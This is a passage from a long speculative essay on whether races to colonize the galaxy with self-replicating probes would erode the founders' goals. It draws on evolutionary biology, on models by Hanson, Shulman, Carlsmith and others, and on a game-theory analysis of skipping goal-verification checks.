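Like these bacteria, each seed would have a single parent and inherit everything from it, so a fault in the copying process would be passed on with any improvement it happened to cause. This helps hypermutators. But they spread in the LTEE because random mutation was the only source of improvements, whereas colonists could design improvements, test them and then copy them exactly. Technology has also nearly stopped improving in Hanson's model, which puts colonists in the position of the well-adapted population, where selection favours accurate copying.

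Selection would favour accurate copying only of whatever affects speed and survival, so the damage in the formula does not include a change of goals that affects neither. The goals might still be copied accurately, because a cell copies its unimportant DNA with the same enzymes as its essential genes, and selection for accuracy in the genes keeps the rest accurate too. A single hash of the whole program would protect colonists' goals in the same way, but selection would not preserve a separate check on goals.

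Bacteria that copy their DNA inaccurately can survive for a long time when the errors do little harm. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (Ramiro, Durão and colleagues, 2020) describes strains of *E. coli* in the mouse gut with mutation rates up to a thousand times normal. These strains persisted beside ordinary ones for more than 1,000 generations, and some lineages accumulated over 600 mutations. This is consistent with each harmful mutation reducing fitness by no more than about one part in 10,000 per generation. Selection would be weaker still against a change of goals that did not affect reproduction at all.

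Selection also stops improving accuracy once the remaining gains are too small to outweigh luck, a point biologists call the drift limit. If corrupted programs ruin one seed in a million, then by the earlier break-even figures, preventing those losses is worth a delay of about seven minutes per generation. That advantage is far too small for selection to favor in a race. But selection would also hardly act against a check that takes a few minutes, if the founder's design already includes one.

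### Error thresholds

If copying is inaccurate enough, selection cannot preserve even the best design. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in the 1970s. Suppose a genome has L letters and each has a chance u of being miscopied. The chance of a perfect copy is then about e^(−uL). If the best version reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, it keeps its lead only while

σ · e^(−uL) > 1, or u < ln σ / L

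For moderate values of σ, the limit is roughly one error per genome, which Sniegowski (2017) writes in another lecture as u = 1/L. A genome of L = 10,000 letters can tolerate about one error per 10,000 letters copied. RNA viruses make between one error per 10,000 letters and one per million, so the least accurate may be near the limit.

The error catastrophe beyond this threshold is a collapse of inherited information, whereas Kowald's concerned machinery. It does not necessarily mean extinction, since, as Sniegowski notes, the original theory assumes an infinite population, which cannot die out. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows with a simple model that the threshold is the point at which mutants are no longer at a disadvantage against the best version. Crossing it resembles the best version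 losing a competition to more robust rivals.

For colonists, the formula means that good hardware alone would not protect a large program. If most bits in an exabyte program mattered, the roughly 8,000 errors that even very good storage lets through would put the lineage far beyond the threshold. Recopying the damaged blocks keeps the lineage far below the threshold, however long the program is.

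### When slower replicators win

A high error rate can also change which kind of replicator wins. Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this in 2001 with Avida, a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they took pairs of programs with a common ancestor and evolved one at a low mutation rate and the other at a high one. The programs that evolved at the low rate replicated faster. They won when the two kinds competed at low mutation rates, but the slower kind won once the rate was high enough.

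The slower programs won because more of their mutated offspring still worked. As an illustration, suppose a fast type has ten offspring per generation and 90 percent of its mutations are lethal, while a slow type has seven offspring and only 30 percent of its mutations are lethal. At an average of 0.1 mutations per offspring, the fast type has 9.1 survivors and the slow type 6.8. At one mutation per offspring, the fast type has 4.1 and the slow type 5.2. The slow type has more survivors when the average is above about 0.6 mutations per offspring.

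Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". They picture fitness as a landscape, with a fast but fragile design on a narrow peak and a robust one on a broad plateau. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that later laboratory work extended the Avida result to viruses that infect bacteria. But the effect depends on the error rate being close to the fragile type's error threshold. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, fragile types beat robust ones in every pairing but one, and in that pairing the fragile type was already close to its threshold.

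Something similar happens in artificial replicators. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes networks that reproduce with a high mutation rate. As they evolved, the share of lethal mutations fell, and the share with little or no effect rose.

A lineage of colonists that saves time by copying carelessly would come under selection pressure to tolerate its own mistakes, and a design that tolerates mistakes also lets more changes to its goals persist. Encrypted seeds are at the other extreme, because any change destroys them. They would lose badly to robust seeds if errors were common, so encryption is practical only for a lineage that already copies very accurately.

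### Luck at the edge of a range

Luck matters more at the edge of a spreading population than in its interior. In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues grew bacterial colonies from a well-mixed drop of two strains that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. As the colonies grew, they soon separated into sectors of a single colour. Only the few cells at the edge leave descendants on new ground, so whichever strain happens to be ahead in one place takes over the ground beyond it. A mutation can spread in the same way, a process biologists call gene surfing.

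Harmful mutations can surf too. Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues (2013), in *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions*, simulated a species spreading along a line of small local populations. They assumed that 90 percent of the mutations with any effect were harmful. Fitness rose in the long-settled areas because selection spread useful mutations. It fell steadily at the front because each new population inherited the mutations of its few founders, good or bad. They call this accumulated damage "expansion load".

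Their formula shows how much weaker selection is at the front. If a harmful mutation lowers fitness by s, the chance that it takes over there is about

p = (e^(2sₑ) − 1) / (e^(4sₑK) − 1), with sₑ = s · m · ln(2/m) / (2r)

Selection at the front acts as if the mutation lowered fitness by sₑ instead of s. If a full local population (K) is 100, the share that migrates each generation (m) is a tenth, and the growth rate (r) is 0.69, or roughly a doubling per generation, then sₑ is about a fifth of s. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 percent then has a 0.3 percent chance of taking over at the front, compared with 0.04 percent in a settled population of the same size. Its chance at the front is much closer to the 0.5 percent chance of a mutation with no effect. Faster growth weakens selection further.

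The damage can last for thousands of generations after the expansion ends, because nearly all individuals behind the front descend from those that lived on it. The damage is less uniform across a two-dimensional front, where different mutations take over in different places, and selection removes it faster after the expansion. Peischl and colleagues also looked for this kind of damage in people. Comparing two groups, they classed as harmful more than 27 percent of the gene variants found only in people from outside Africa and 21 percent of those found only in Africans. The difference is consistent with harmful mutations building up during the spread out of Africa. A population bottleneck could also produce such an excess, but in their simulations only an unrealistically severe one did.

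Bacteria provide a more controlled test. In *Accumulation of deleterious mutations during bacterial range expansions* (2017), Bosshard, Dupanloup and colleagues let bacteria spread over agar plates for about 1,650 generations. Strains with a high mutation rate gradually grew less well, as the theory predicts, while strains with a lower rate did not. In *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues later sequenced ten of the high-mutation lines. Useful mutations had mostly affected processes in and around the cell membrane, while harmful ones were scattered over the whole genome. The change in fitness depended on both chance and whether useful mutations were still available.

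Luck would matter even more on a space frontier than in these experiments, because a single seed can found a colony and, in Hanson's model, each colony at the edge has only one surviving successor on average. But luck can spread only the faults that get through copying, and exactly copied programs would have almost none. Small inherited flaws in hardware resemble expansion load more closely, since a colony might pass on a slightly inefficient furnace many times before a faster lineage overtook it.

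Altered goals that leave speed unchanged would spread like the strains that differed only in colour. Luck would not raise their expected share of the frontier, which depends on how often copying errors create them, but it would make their distribution patchier. The founder's goals might survive throughout some sectors and disappear completely from others.

### Faster spread

Cane toads are a well-known example of selection at a frontier. People brought them to Queensland in 1935, and their range expanded by about ten kilometres a year at first and later about five times as fast. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that toads with longer legs moved faster and were the first to reach new areas. In a process biologists call spatial sorting, the fastest toads gather at the front and breed with one another, so their offspring tend to be faster still.

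The fastest movers do not always win when a population spreads. Reiter, Rulands and Frey (2014), in *Range Expansion of Heterogeneous Populations*, simulated microbes that had to divide their effort between moving and reproducing. Fast reproducers did best for about the first 15 generations, but types that divided their effort roughly equally later took over the front. Hanson's colonists face a similar choice between growing and flying.

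*Influence of invasion on natural selection in dispersal-structured populations* (Navidad Maeso, Patriarca and Heinsalu, 2022) describes a simulation in which fast-moving types filled the empty space first, but slower types that formed dense clusters often replaced them. Space colonists may rarely see such replacement, since Hanson expects settled oases to be hard to take.

Variety might even make a population spread faster. *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs* models a species in which some strains reproduce quickly and others travel far. A mixture of the two advances faster than either does alone. Exact copies are all alike, but colonists could get the same benefit by storing two seed designs in one program and launching both. If they relied on copying errors for variety instead, the errors would not need to be frequent. *Are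 Anomalous Invasion Speeds Robust to Demographic Stochasticity?* describes an earlier model in which changing a small mutation rate did not affect the invasion's speed, although it predicts that chance would alter this result.

### Do frontiers raise mutation rates?

Expansion might also favour careless copying directly. In *Evolving mutation rate advances the invasion speed of a sexual species*, Cobben, Mitesser and Kubisch (2017) simulated animals spreading across a landscape that grew steadily warmer. Each animal inherited a preferred temperature, a tendency to move and a mutation rate, and all three could evolve. The population spent 10,000 generations confined to its home range before it could spread.

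As the animals spread, movement and mutation rates both rose at the front. An animal could settle warmer ground only if it had the right temperature preference, and lineages that mutated more often produced that preference sooner. When Cobben and colleagues held the mutation rate at a fixed low level, the species spread more slowly. When they made 90 percent of mutations lethal, the mutation rate still rose, but its peak was ten times lower. Mutation rates fell again once the animals had filled the landscape, which took 1,000 to 1,500 generations.

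Romero-Mujalli, Jeltsch and Tiedemann (2019), in *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species*, doubt that mutation rates would rise this way in nature. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, which soon separates a gene that causes mutations from any useful mutations it has produced. They simulated a single population of 1,000 animals in a changing climate. When the animals inherited the mutation gene separately from the trait under selection, the mutation rate rose only if at least half of all mutations were useful and the climate changed fast. They argue that Cobben and colleagues' model makes useful mutations unrealistically common, because each mutation is equally likely to raise or lower an animal's preferred temperature.

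Their objection to the share of useful mutations is convincing, but their model doesn't settle the question because its population never spreads. Cobben and colleagues had found that expansion keeps the genes that set the mutation rate together with useful mutations, since a few related founders start each new population. When they replaced expansion with an irregularly warming climate, the mutation rate no longer rose.

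Seeds do not reproduce sexually, so the shuffling that might prevent high mutation rates in animals would not protect colonists. They are protected instead by being able to adapt without mutations, because a seed can learn about its new system and still give its offspring the original program. Only colonists that needed mutations to adapt would face the pressure in Cobben and colleagues' model. Selection could lower their error rate again once the race was over, but that might be too late, because it would not restore goals that had already changed.

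## Do races select for value drift?

A colonization race could change goals in three ways. They might change at random, because nothing at the frontier prevents it. Selection might favour goals that make colonists faster. Or it might favour lineages that mutate easily, whatever they turn into. Exact copying would prevent random changes, but a fast founder could still outrun a slow one, so each possibility needs its own answer.

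### Goals that make no difference to the race

Suppose a seed carries an instruction to build habitats around every star its lineage owns, but only after the last free star has been claimed. Until then, it behaves exactly like a seed without the instruction. Goals like this are called deferred goals because they tell colonists what to do with resources once expansion is over. They are nearly neutral at the frontier, since a lineage that loses them becomes hardly any faster.

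Selection therefore does not remove seeds that have lost their deferred goals. Nothing goes wrong that would reveal the loss either, because no seed uses these goals until the race is over. If each copying has a chance u of losing them and nothing restores them, the share of lines of descent that still have them after n generations is about

e^(−un)

In the earlier example of a disc the size of the Galaxy, colonists reach the edge after 5,000 generations.

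| Chance of loss per generation | Share intact at the edge | Share intact over the whole disc |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| One in 10,000 | 61% | 72% |
| One in 1,000 | under 1% | 8% |

The share over the whole disc is higher because colonists reach the inner stars after fewer generations. This calculation assumes that each colony keeps the goals it started with.

Random loss is thus a serious danger to a lineage that copies carelessly, even if nobody gains from it. But a fairly good check prevents most of it. If copying loses the goals once in 1,000 generations and a check catches 99 percent of the losses, the share at the edge with their goals intact rises from under 1 percent to 95 percent. Comparing hashes of the whole program would miss far fewer losses than that.

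Colonists who pass on their goals by teaching have less protection against drift. William Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984) modelled random cultural change, which he expected mainly in matters of little practical value to a society's members. Deferred goals have little practical value while a race lasts. His simulated civilizations also expanded more slowly than models without drift predict, which suggests that some of the changes affected colonization. Selection can act on changes of that kind, and Hanson cites the simulation as a case in which selection effects appeared even over fairly short distances.

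Deferred goals stop being neutral once colonists act on them. In Hanson's account, which kind of colonist inherits a region behind the frontier depends partly on how often each kind left settlers there. Suppose two kinds pass through in equal numbers, and one leaves settlers at one oasis in ten while the other leaves them at one in a hundred. If the settlers then spread equally fast, the first kind ends up with about 91 percent of the region. Hanson adds that colonists who settle earlier can claim more of the deserted oases around them. A founder that tells its whole lineage to wait until the race is over could therefore lose the interior to mutants that settle sooner.

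In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a message to a mailing list, Hanson considered a correspondent's suggestion that mutations would turn some pioneering replicators into squatters. He found this plausible but had not modelled it, and said it was unclear how much mutation there would be.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Even if deferred goals survive copying, they might slow a lineage down. In 2012, Shulman considered this question by imagining a contest between the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. He concluded that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start turning resources into happy lives.

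Shulman estimated that carrying their goals would slow the Eudaimonians very little. A probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, star maps and technical knowledge, which together might fill many exabytes. Instructions about what to do after the expansion might add a billionth to that. The probe's engines, shielding and factories could outweigh its data storage by several orders of magnitude, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance differences in the spacing of stars would affect the race far more than that.

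The goals might be complicated, since "happy lives" is harder to specify than "expand". But Shulman pointed out that a probe could carry an instruction to obey orders sent out later, behind the frontier. The founder could then work out the details at home while the probes raced, although whoever controlled those orders would control what became of the territory.

By the spiral formula, a small lead can win a wide stretch of frontier, but a lead of a trillionth is too small to do so. In the disc example, a lineage with this advantage would gain a sector about 1.2 light-years wide at the edge, much less than one hop, so chance would have a far larger effect.

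Shulman also relied on the limited size of the reachable universe. He argued that if resources were endless, any speed penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. He thought a speed penalty of one part in a trillion would be negligible over ten billion light-years but overwhelming over a trillion trillion. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach, so the race stops long before a penalty that small would matter.

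He may have been too cautious about the larger distance. If the Locusts can fly over Eudaimonian territory, and the two start ten light-years apart, the Eudaimonians end up with a ball of space about ten trillion light-years across, and the Locusts get everything beyond it. But if the Locusts have to stop at their own oases, they must go around. By the spiral formula, they would close the circle at a distance in light-years that is a number about 480,000 digits long.

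### Burning resources for speed

Locusts might still win by being more wasteful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, imagines them arriving in a galaxy and burning it as fast as possible to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. Colonists who wanted the galaxy for something else would be reluctant to do this. Carlsmith treats the case as a possible failure of the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use.

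Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this increased the amount they could eventually turn into happy lives. Early in the race, one galaxy's resources might help them win many others. Later there would be less left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. The Locusts would have an advantage only in this late stage, when they kept burning resources after the Eudaimonians had stopped.

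That advantage would probably be small. Suppose the two split a sphere of galaxies evenly, and the Eudaimonians stop burning four-fifths of the way to its edge. If the Locusts travel 1 percent faster from there, the Eudaimonians' share of the edge falls from 50 percent to about 48. Nearly half of the galaxies lie in that last fifth, so the Eudaimonians would keep a great deal even if they had burned everything before it. Shulman noted that an even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

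These figures assume that colonists can hold what they have claimed. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that space warfare will favour defenders. A commenter on the talk put the chance that it will at about 80 percent, and so expected unrestrained Locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value. Neither view rests on a detailed model of interstellar war. If attackers had the advantage, the Eudaimonians would have to spend resources on defence for as long as any Locusts remained.

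### Stopping in time

Hanson replied to Shulman that the strategy could work for colonists who control a large share of the frontier at the start. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only after it fell too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Human colonists might well lack the patience, but a founder can program it into a probe.

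A seed with deferred goals needs a rule for when to stop racing, and that rule also has to survive copying. If a copying error makes a colony stop too early, it drops out of the frontier, but one that stops too late, or never, keeps its place. Selection at the frontier therefore removes only the errors that cause early stopping, so in a lineage that copies carelessly, the average stopping time would keep getting later. Some colonists would eventually become Locusts without gaining any speed from it.

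Carlsmith describes a related pressure, in which agents first value power or growth as a means and later come to value it for its own sake. During a race, selection hardly favours either attitude over the other, because both produce the same behaviour. But a colonist that values growth for its own sake doesn't have to maintain a rule for when to stop, and might make decisions slightly faster.

One objection to Shulman is that mutants might drop their deferred goals and outcompete the colonists that keep theirs. He estimates that dropping the goals would make mutants a trillionth faster, which is far too little for selection to spread them. Mutants would become common only if copying errors kept producing them. The goals would then be lost through random errors rather than selection, and exact copying would prevent that.

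Bostrom suggests that some agents may survive competition only by keeping their enjoyment of life "perpetually suppressed". If the race never ended, deferring enjoyment would have the same result. But there is a limit to how far anyone can travel, so the Eudaimonians can eventually stop, although those at the frontier may have to wait billions of years.

### Goals that cannot wait

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls Shulman's reasoning the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", because agents with very different values would all colonize first and pursue their other aims later. The essay accepts that this might leave little for selection to act on. But it gives the example of agents who object to causing "space pollution". They cannot put off this concern, because the pollution happens during the race.

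Many moral goals, such as not lying to rivals or not creating minds that suffer while they build the next launch site, restrict the expansion itself. A commenter on the essay suggests that if suffering were an unavoidable by-product of the most advanced technology, civilizations that refused to cause it would lose to those that didn't care or were willing to cause it for later benefits.

How much a rule slows colonists depends on what it forbids. If a rule puts one star in a hundred off limits because it has inhabited planets, seeds can usually aim for another star nearby, so the lineage may hardly slow down. But if a rule forbids the fastest way to build an industry, and this lengthens each 60-year generation by a year, it slows the lineage as much as a year-long check. In the disc example, a single colony that dropped such a rule would found a lineage that took about half the edge.

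Selection for speed is therefore real, but it acts very unevenly. Within a few thousand generations, it can remove a rule about how to expand while leaving a plan for the resources untouched. A founder can use this difference by turning some rules into deferred goals, for example by having its colonists repair damage later instead of avoiding it. Later repair would work for pollution, but it cannot undo suffering or bring back an inhabited world.

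Agents who care about value drift cannot postpone preventing it. Carlsmith lists this concern among the possible disadvantages of good values, since agents who do not mind what their descendants value can skip the work of keeping values stable. Their advantage is at most the time and resources the checks would take, which would be very small for a comparison of hashes and considerable for years of behavioural tests.

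### Founders who already differ

Exact copying prevents new variants, but, as Bostrom argued about humanity, it has no effect on differences that already exist. The result depends on both how the founders start and how they copy themselves:

| | Founders share the same goals | Founders have different goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful copying** | Every lineage keeps the same goals, and selection has no differences to act on. | No lineage changes its goals, but those of the fastest founders take a growing share of the territory. |
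| **Careless copying** | Deferred goals decay at random, and faster variants spread when they appear. | The fastest founders' goals spread at first, but copying errors change those goals too. |

If the founders differ and copy themselves faithfully, the typical colonist's values can change completely even though no lineage's values have drifted. Faithful copying even helps this selection, because a fast founder's descendants stay fast. A founder that copied carelessly might lose its lead as its descendants mutated into slower types.

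Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group may lose what it owns and die out, or it may survive, perhaps with as many members as before, while its share of everything shrinks. If settled oases are hard to conquer, slow founders at a space frontier would probably survive with a shrinking share. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because they would never reach resources they could have used well.

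The same distinction between founders and copies applies to whole civilizations. According to *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a civilization that fixes its values early is exposed only to selection between civilizations. Otherwise, selection among its own members probably matters much more than selection between civilizations, because members have far more opportunity to compete. One commenter doubts that selection between civilizations has much effect, because if ships can travel at close to light speed, a civilization with a mild interest in expansion will spread almost as fast as a fanatical one.

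### Mutant probes that consume their parents

Some changes of goals could spread without making a lineage faster. Forgan, for example, modeled predatory mutant probes that no longer recognize their relatives and use them as raw material. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology, in which predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles because predators starve when prey become scarce. Forgan concluded that predation would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we see none.

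Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant probe differs from a fox in one important way. It can still mine asteroids, so it does not starve when it runs out of prey. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = Ay − γy + δxy + Bx

The originals replicate at rate α, and a fraction B of them turn into mutants per unit of time. The mutants replicate from raw material at rate A and break down at rate γ. The β term describes how quickly mutants consume originals, and the δ term describes how much the mutants grow as a result.

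If A is greater than γ, the mutants multiply even without prey. Once there are more than (α − B)/β mutants, the originals decline and never recover. Chen and colleagues find that the mutants replace them completely and then spread about as fast as the originals would have. This happens even if B is zero and the mutation occurs only once.

The mutants in the paper's main example breed more slowly than the originals, with a net growth rate of 0.75 without prey, compared with 0.99 for the originals. If we remove only predation from the equations, the originals keep multiplying, and there are only about four mutants for every hundred originals. The mutants win because they eat the originals, so this is selection for aggression rather than speed.

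The result is a warning about probes that live close together, but it is weaker evidence about a frontier between stars, because the equations ignore distance and let every mutant reach every original. Across interstellar distances, settled oases may be too hard to attack. Nobody knows realistic values for the coefficients, and Chen and colleagues draw only qualitative conclusions from them.

Chen and colleagues also advise designers against linking a probe's search for material to its ability to recognize its relatives, because one mutation might then disrupt both. The resulting mutants might live only on the original probes, which would hold down the total number of probes and slow the exploration of the Galaxy. This advice is surprising because an obvious precaution is a "kill code" that disables any probe that has changed too much to recognize the others as its own kind.

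This advice suits designers who want as many probes as possible and don't mind what the probes have become. Founders who care about their descendants' goals should prefer the outcome that Chen and colleagues want to avoid. In one of their extreme examples, the mutants cannot replicate without prey and break down very quickly. The originals stop multiplying but survive, and the populations settle at about 47,600 originals and two mutants.

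### Does a race reward mutability itself?

A race might favour lineages that change easily, because they find improvements sooner. Mutator strains of bacteria spread this way. Mutation rates also rose at the front in Cobben and colleagues' simulation of animals moving into warmer ground. Part of that rise came from feedback between movement and mutation. Animals that moved more had to adapt to new temperatures sooner, which favoured a higher mutation rate, and more mutation produced animals that moved more. Mutation rates became very high only when the tendency to move was also high.

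Whether colonists would need mutations to adapt depends on what they inherit. Hanson suggests they might inherit either fixed habits, such as launching seeds a set number of years after landing, or a desire to win, in which case they would work out the best strategy themselves. Fixed habits would become a handicap wherever conditions changed. For example, oases thin out at the edge of the Galaxy, where Hanson expects colonists to stay longer and fly more slowly. Lineages with fixed habits would need a lucky mutation to make that change, so some mutability would help them. Colonists who could plan would foresee the edge thousands of years ahead and adjust without changing their goals or program.

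Another argument for lasting mutability is that a replicator's parts may have partly separate interests, and each part benefits if the others are willing to change. If the parts have roughly equal power, all of them stay somewhat changeable, and the replicator keeps mutating even though it could copy itself almost perfectly. On this view, even a tiny mutation rate would tend to rise toward some stable level.

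The argument is more convincing for a colony than for a seed. A colony might contain factions that want to rewrite one another's goals, and whichever faction controlled the launch site could decide what the next seeds value. If a seed runs a single program that is copied whole, no part can reproduce without the others, so a part gains no descendants by making the rest less stable. Error correction can also keep the initial mutation rate so low that no variant more prone to mutation ever arises for selection to favour.

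Selection for mutability is therefore the least likely of the three dangers for colonists with mature technology who copy their programs exactly. It would be a greater danger early in an expansion, when large improvements were still possible and colonists might be tempted to let their designs vary in the hope of finding those improvements first.

### Would the winners' lives be worth living?

Even if a race did eliminate every goal except expansion, the winners' lives might still be good, as Hanson suggests in his account of the frontier. Their hardships would seem normal to them. He presents this as a forecast and does not say whether we should welcome it.

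Carlsmith is less hopeful but does not think a world of Locusts would necessarily be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, so they would not be mindless. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious to some degree, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Whether it would also contain joy, beauty or friendship depends on how closely these are correlated with competitive success. Carlsmith doubts that the correlation would survive strong selection, since optimizing for one thing usually weakens its correlation with others. Bostrom describes the worst case as a highly advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and so nobody benefits from its wealth.

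However, a good life at the frontier would not satisfy every founder. A founder that wanted to fill the Galaxy with habitats would have failed if its descendants were happy but no longer pursued that goal. Hanson notes that colonists with such goals might prefer to lose the race if winning meant giving up too much.

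## Would rivals who care about their goals skip checking, and could they agree not to?

Selection can spread a careless lineage without anyone wanting it to, as when a colony loses its instruction to verify its copies and launches sooner. But a founder that decides beforehand whether its seeds will check their copies has to weigh the territory it would win by skipping checks against the territory where its goals would be lost. For example, if it wants habitats around every star, it gains nothing from stars whose owners no longer care about habitats.

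Hanson drew a similar distinction in a 1998 message. If nobody can enforce property rights in space, he wrote, we can predict how colonists behave from selection alone. If property rights can change their behaviour, that behaviour depends on what they value, which he was not sure how to predict. Even if some colonists would rather lose the race, Hanson expects faster ones to prevail farther out. A founder can choose carefulness for its own lineage, but that doesn't stop other founders, or its own mutants, from going faster.

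### The checking game

Suppose two founders each hold half the frontier of the earlier disc when its radius is 10 light-years. The radius grows to 50,000 light-years over 5,000 generations. Each founder decides at the start, without knowing the other's choice, whether its lineage will spend a month per generation on a goal check that catches every change.

If both rivals check or both skip checking, each keeps half the edge. If only one skips, the boundaries on both sides bend toward the careful lineage, and by the spiral formula the lineage that skips gets about 64 percent of the edge and nearly the same share of the disc.

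How much of this is worth having depends on how often unchecked copies lose the founder's goals. If it happens once in 25,000 copies, about 82 percent of the skipper's lines of descent still have those goals at the edge. The founder's payoff is the share of the edge that its lineage holds with its goals intact, which is 0.64 × 0.82, or 0.53. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
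|---|---|---|
| **Founder checks** | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| **Founder skips** | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The founder gets more by skipping the check, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip it and each gets 0.41 instead of the 0.50 they would each get if both checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if copying is much less reliable, because checking is then better whatever the rival does. If one in 1,000 unchecked copies ends up with altered goals, a side that skips checking while its rival checks would win 64 percent of the edge, but its goals would survive in less than half a percent of it.

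If u is the chance that an unchecked copy goes astray, skipping pays against a careful rival only while

0.643 · e^(−5,000u) > 0.5

Against a rival that checks, a founder does better by skipping when u is below about 1 in 20,000. Against a rival that skips, the founder compares half the edge with the 36 percent it would keep by checking alone, and skipping is better when u is below about 1 in 15,000. Between the two thresholds, each founder wants to do whatever the other does, so two founders who trusted each other would both check, and neither would have a reason to skip.

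The thresholds depend heavily on how long the check takes:

| Check per generation | Edge won by a lone skipper | Skipping pays against a careful rival if errors are rarer than | Checking is always better if errors are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 53% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| One month | 64% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| One year | 99.7% | 1 in 7,200 | about 1 in 1,000 |

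A month-long check limits the damage because a founder that checks alone still gets 36 percent of the edge, so founders who choose sensibly will not both skip if that would leave each with less. A year-long check offers hardly any such protection, since a founder that checks alone keeps only 0.3 percent. If one copy in 1,500 goes astray and both founders skip the year-long check, each has its goals intact in less than 2 percent of the edge, but neither can do better by checking alone. If both check, each gets 50 percent.

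Slow checks, such as watching how each seed behaves, therefore make the game most dangerous. Comparing hashes delays rivals so little that they have hardly any reason to skip it. By the same formula, a 17-minute comparison is worth making if it keeps more than about one copy in 900,000 from losing its goals.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs measure fidelity at the edge of the disc, where it is lowest. For a founder that cares equally about every star, the month-long check becomes worthwhile against a careful rival at about 1 in 14,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

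The game also treats a colony with altered goals as worthless to the founder. But some errors might be mild, such as building smaller habitats than the founder wanted. If an altered colony were worth half as much as a faithful one, skipping checks would benefit the founder as long as the chance of an error was no more than about 1 in 8,500.

Caring about the rival's goals instead favors checking. Suppose copies go astray once in 25,000, and each founder values a star that serves its rival's goals half as much as one that serves its own. If the rival checks, a founder gets 0.75 by checking and 0.70 by skipping. If the rival skips, the founder gets 0.62 by checking and 0.61 by skipping. Checking is better in both cases, so founders with fairly similar goals might not need an agreement.

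A founder that cares only about territory has no dilemma, because it gains by skipping checks against a careful rival and loses nothing if both skip. This gives it an advantage in negotiations. If copies go astray once in 25,000 and talks fail, both lineages skip, and the founder that cares about its goals gets a payoff of 0.41. That founder would do at least as well under any agreement that made both sides check and left it at least 41 percent of the frontier. Its rival could therefore demand up to 59 percent in return for spending a month per generation on checking.

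### Racing only at the borders

A founder could make different choices for different parts of its lineage. In 1998, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, where the colonists within each region share an ancestor. They would concentrate their region's resources on its border and might leave its interior relatively untouched. Hanson replied that he doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but that somebody would have to work out a model.

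The spiral formula gives a rough answer for checking. Suppose a founder tells only the colonies next to its rival to skip the month's check, and their descendants skip it too. These colonies keep pace with a careless rival, so the founder keeps its half of the frontier. They also outrun the founder's careful colonies and take the 14 percent of the frontier that the rival would otherwise have taken from them. But if copies go astray once in 25,000, about 82 percent of that territory still has the founder's goals. The founder gets 0.47, compared with 0.41 for skipping everywhere and 0.36 for checking everywhere.

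If both founders race only at their borders, each gets 0.47. They still face a prisoner's dilemma, because a founder that raced only at its borders against a rival that checked everywhere would get 0.59. But without an agreement, each founder now loses about 5 percent of what it could have had, instead of 18 percent.

Hanson was right that the interior would change, because careless colonies spread into it from the border. But most of the interior would still be careful after 50,000 light-years, which supports Dai's idea that competition doesn't have to affect a whole region equally.

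### Futures that nobody chooses

Two founders who both skip checks end up with a result neither wanted. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a similar outcome at the scale of a civilization, where competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. It differs from a compromise that leaves every side partly dissatisfied, because the parties to a compromise have chosen it.

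His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so their growing populations tended to win conflicts over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. The world became agricultural over thousands of years, and Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether it should.

In an interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says the test is whether anyone chose the outcome beforehand. People living in a future that no one chose may well find it reasonable.

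The paper describes two ways competition could have lasting effects. If technology stops improving, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may remain dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what actors value, so that even if they later gain control of their future, they choose according to the new values. Colonists who skip checks face this second danger. If peace came after 5,000 generations, the descendants negotiating it might no longer share the founders' goals.

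Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

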